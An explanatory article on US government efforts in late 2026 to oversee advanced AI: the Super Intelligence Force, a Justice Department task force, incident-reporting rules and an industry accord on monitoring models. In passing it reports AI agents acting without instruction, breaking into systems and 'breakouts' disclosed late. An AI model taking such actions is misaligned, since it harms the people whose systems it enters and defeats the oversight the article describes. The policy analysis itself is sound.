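Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton's office dissolved CTIIC before he took over.

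The Force first met on 15 October, and Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that it had formally adopted its charter. According to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, an Italian account of the charter, AI laboratories are ultimately responsible for the risks their models create, while the government enforces existing law. The charter therefore addresses who should be held responsible when an agent acts outside its instructions, but not necessarily who should be recorded as the culprit.

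The charter also covers how federal officials learn about AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a review of how companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), with recommendations for improvement under existing law. According to Hindustan Times, the Force is also supposed to consider whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government.

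Michael leads the committee on reporting and response. The White House assigned him to develop ways for laboratories to provide "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). A breach or a jailbreak normally involves an outsider, but "hacks" could mean hacks of a laboratory or hacks by its models. The Force seems to want reports of both. It has warned laboratories that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

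The day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the guidance that asks companies to send explanations of control incidents to CAISSI and SISC. Michael's committee could build on that arrangement or replace it with another channel. A single report that also goes to the FBI would serve investigators best, but the Force hasn't said publicly whether the FBI will receive these warnings.

The Force doesn't investigate incidents. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which the attorney general created on 13 October and announced on 5 November. Its members include the FBI, and it is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Prosecutors should tell the task force about AI cases when it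 asks, both when they open an investigation and before they bring charges. If it asks consistently, one office would know about every federal AI case and could notice that several separate break-ins involved the same model acting without human direction.

The task force's founding memorandum, however, focuses on "misuse" by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to the passage quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company whose agent acted in ways the company didn't intend would be covered only if running the agent was itself unlawful, which is the question the Hawley-Murphy bill is meant to answer. One of the task force's leaders said, though, that the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

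### What the Force has produced so far

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or 12 February if it began with the first meeting, when the White House formally established the group. Wiles can extend the mandate or pass the work to another body. A separate risk study led by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", which ought to include agents acting without instruction.

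By early December the Force appeared to have published only summaries of its meetings. On 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how to get infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Legal protection would help in the Ohio case, because the utility might hesitate to admit that its own password had been in a public file.

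On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the September accord. The White House's account, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, sets these dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for monitoring models, including whether they access systems "in unexpected ways" |
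| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these commitments requires a company to tell the government about an incident. The monitoring could still help companies notice incidents sooner.

### The argument over binding law

Trahan told CNN that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. There is precedent for her concern, since both CTIIC and the Cyber Safety Review Board disappeared when an administration no longer wanted them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, questioned whether the Force would produce concrete protections or be a public-relations exercise. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, also wants Congress to legislate, and considers the Great American AI Act a serious draft that needs changes.

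Clayton expects the rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve. The comparison partly helps his critics, because both agencies can examine firms and penalize them. Trump argues that regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China. Speed is also a practical reason to start with voluntary protocols. Michael's committee could have one working by February, while Congress has spent months on a draft that its sponsors have introduced only in part. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

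Events in 2026 support the critics on reporting. CNA notes that companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late. A legal deadline would have addressed delays like OpenAI's in reporting the Medicare breach. It would have helped much less with the false tip in Philadelphia, because a company must report only once it knows it has something to report.
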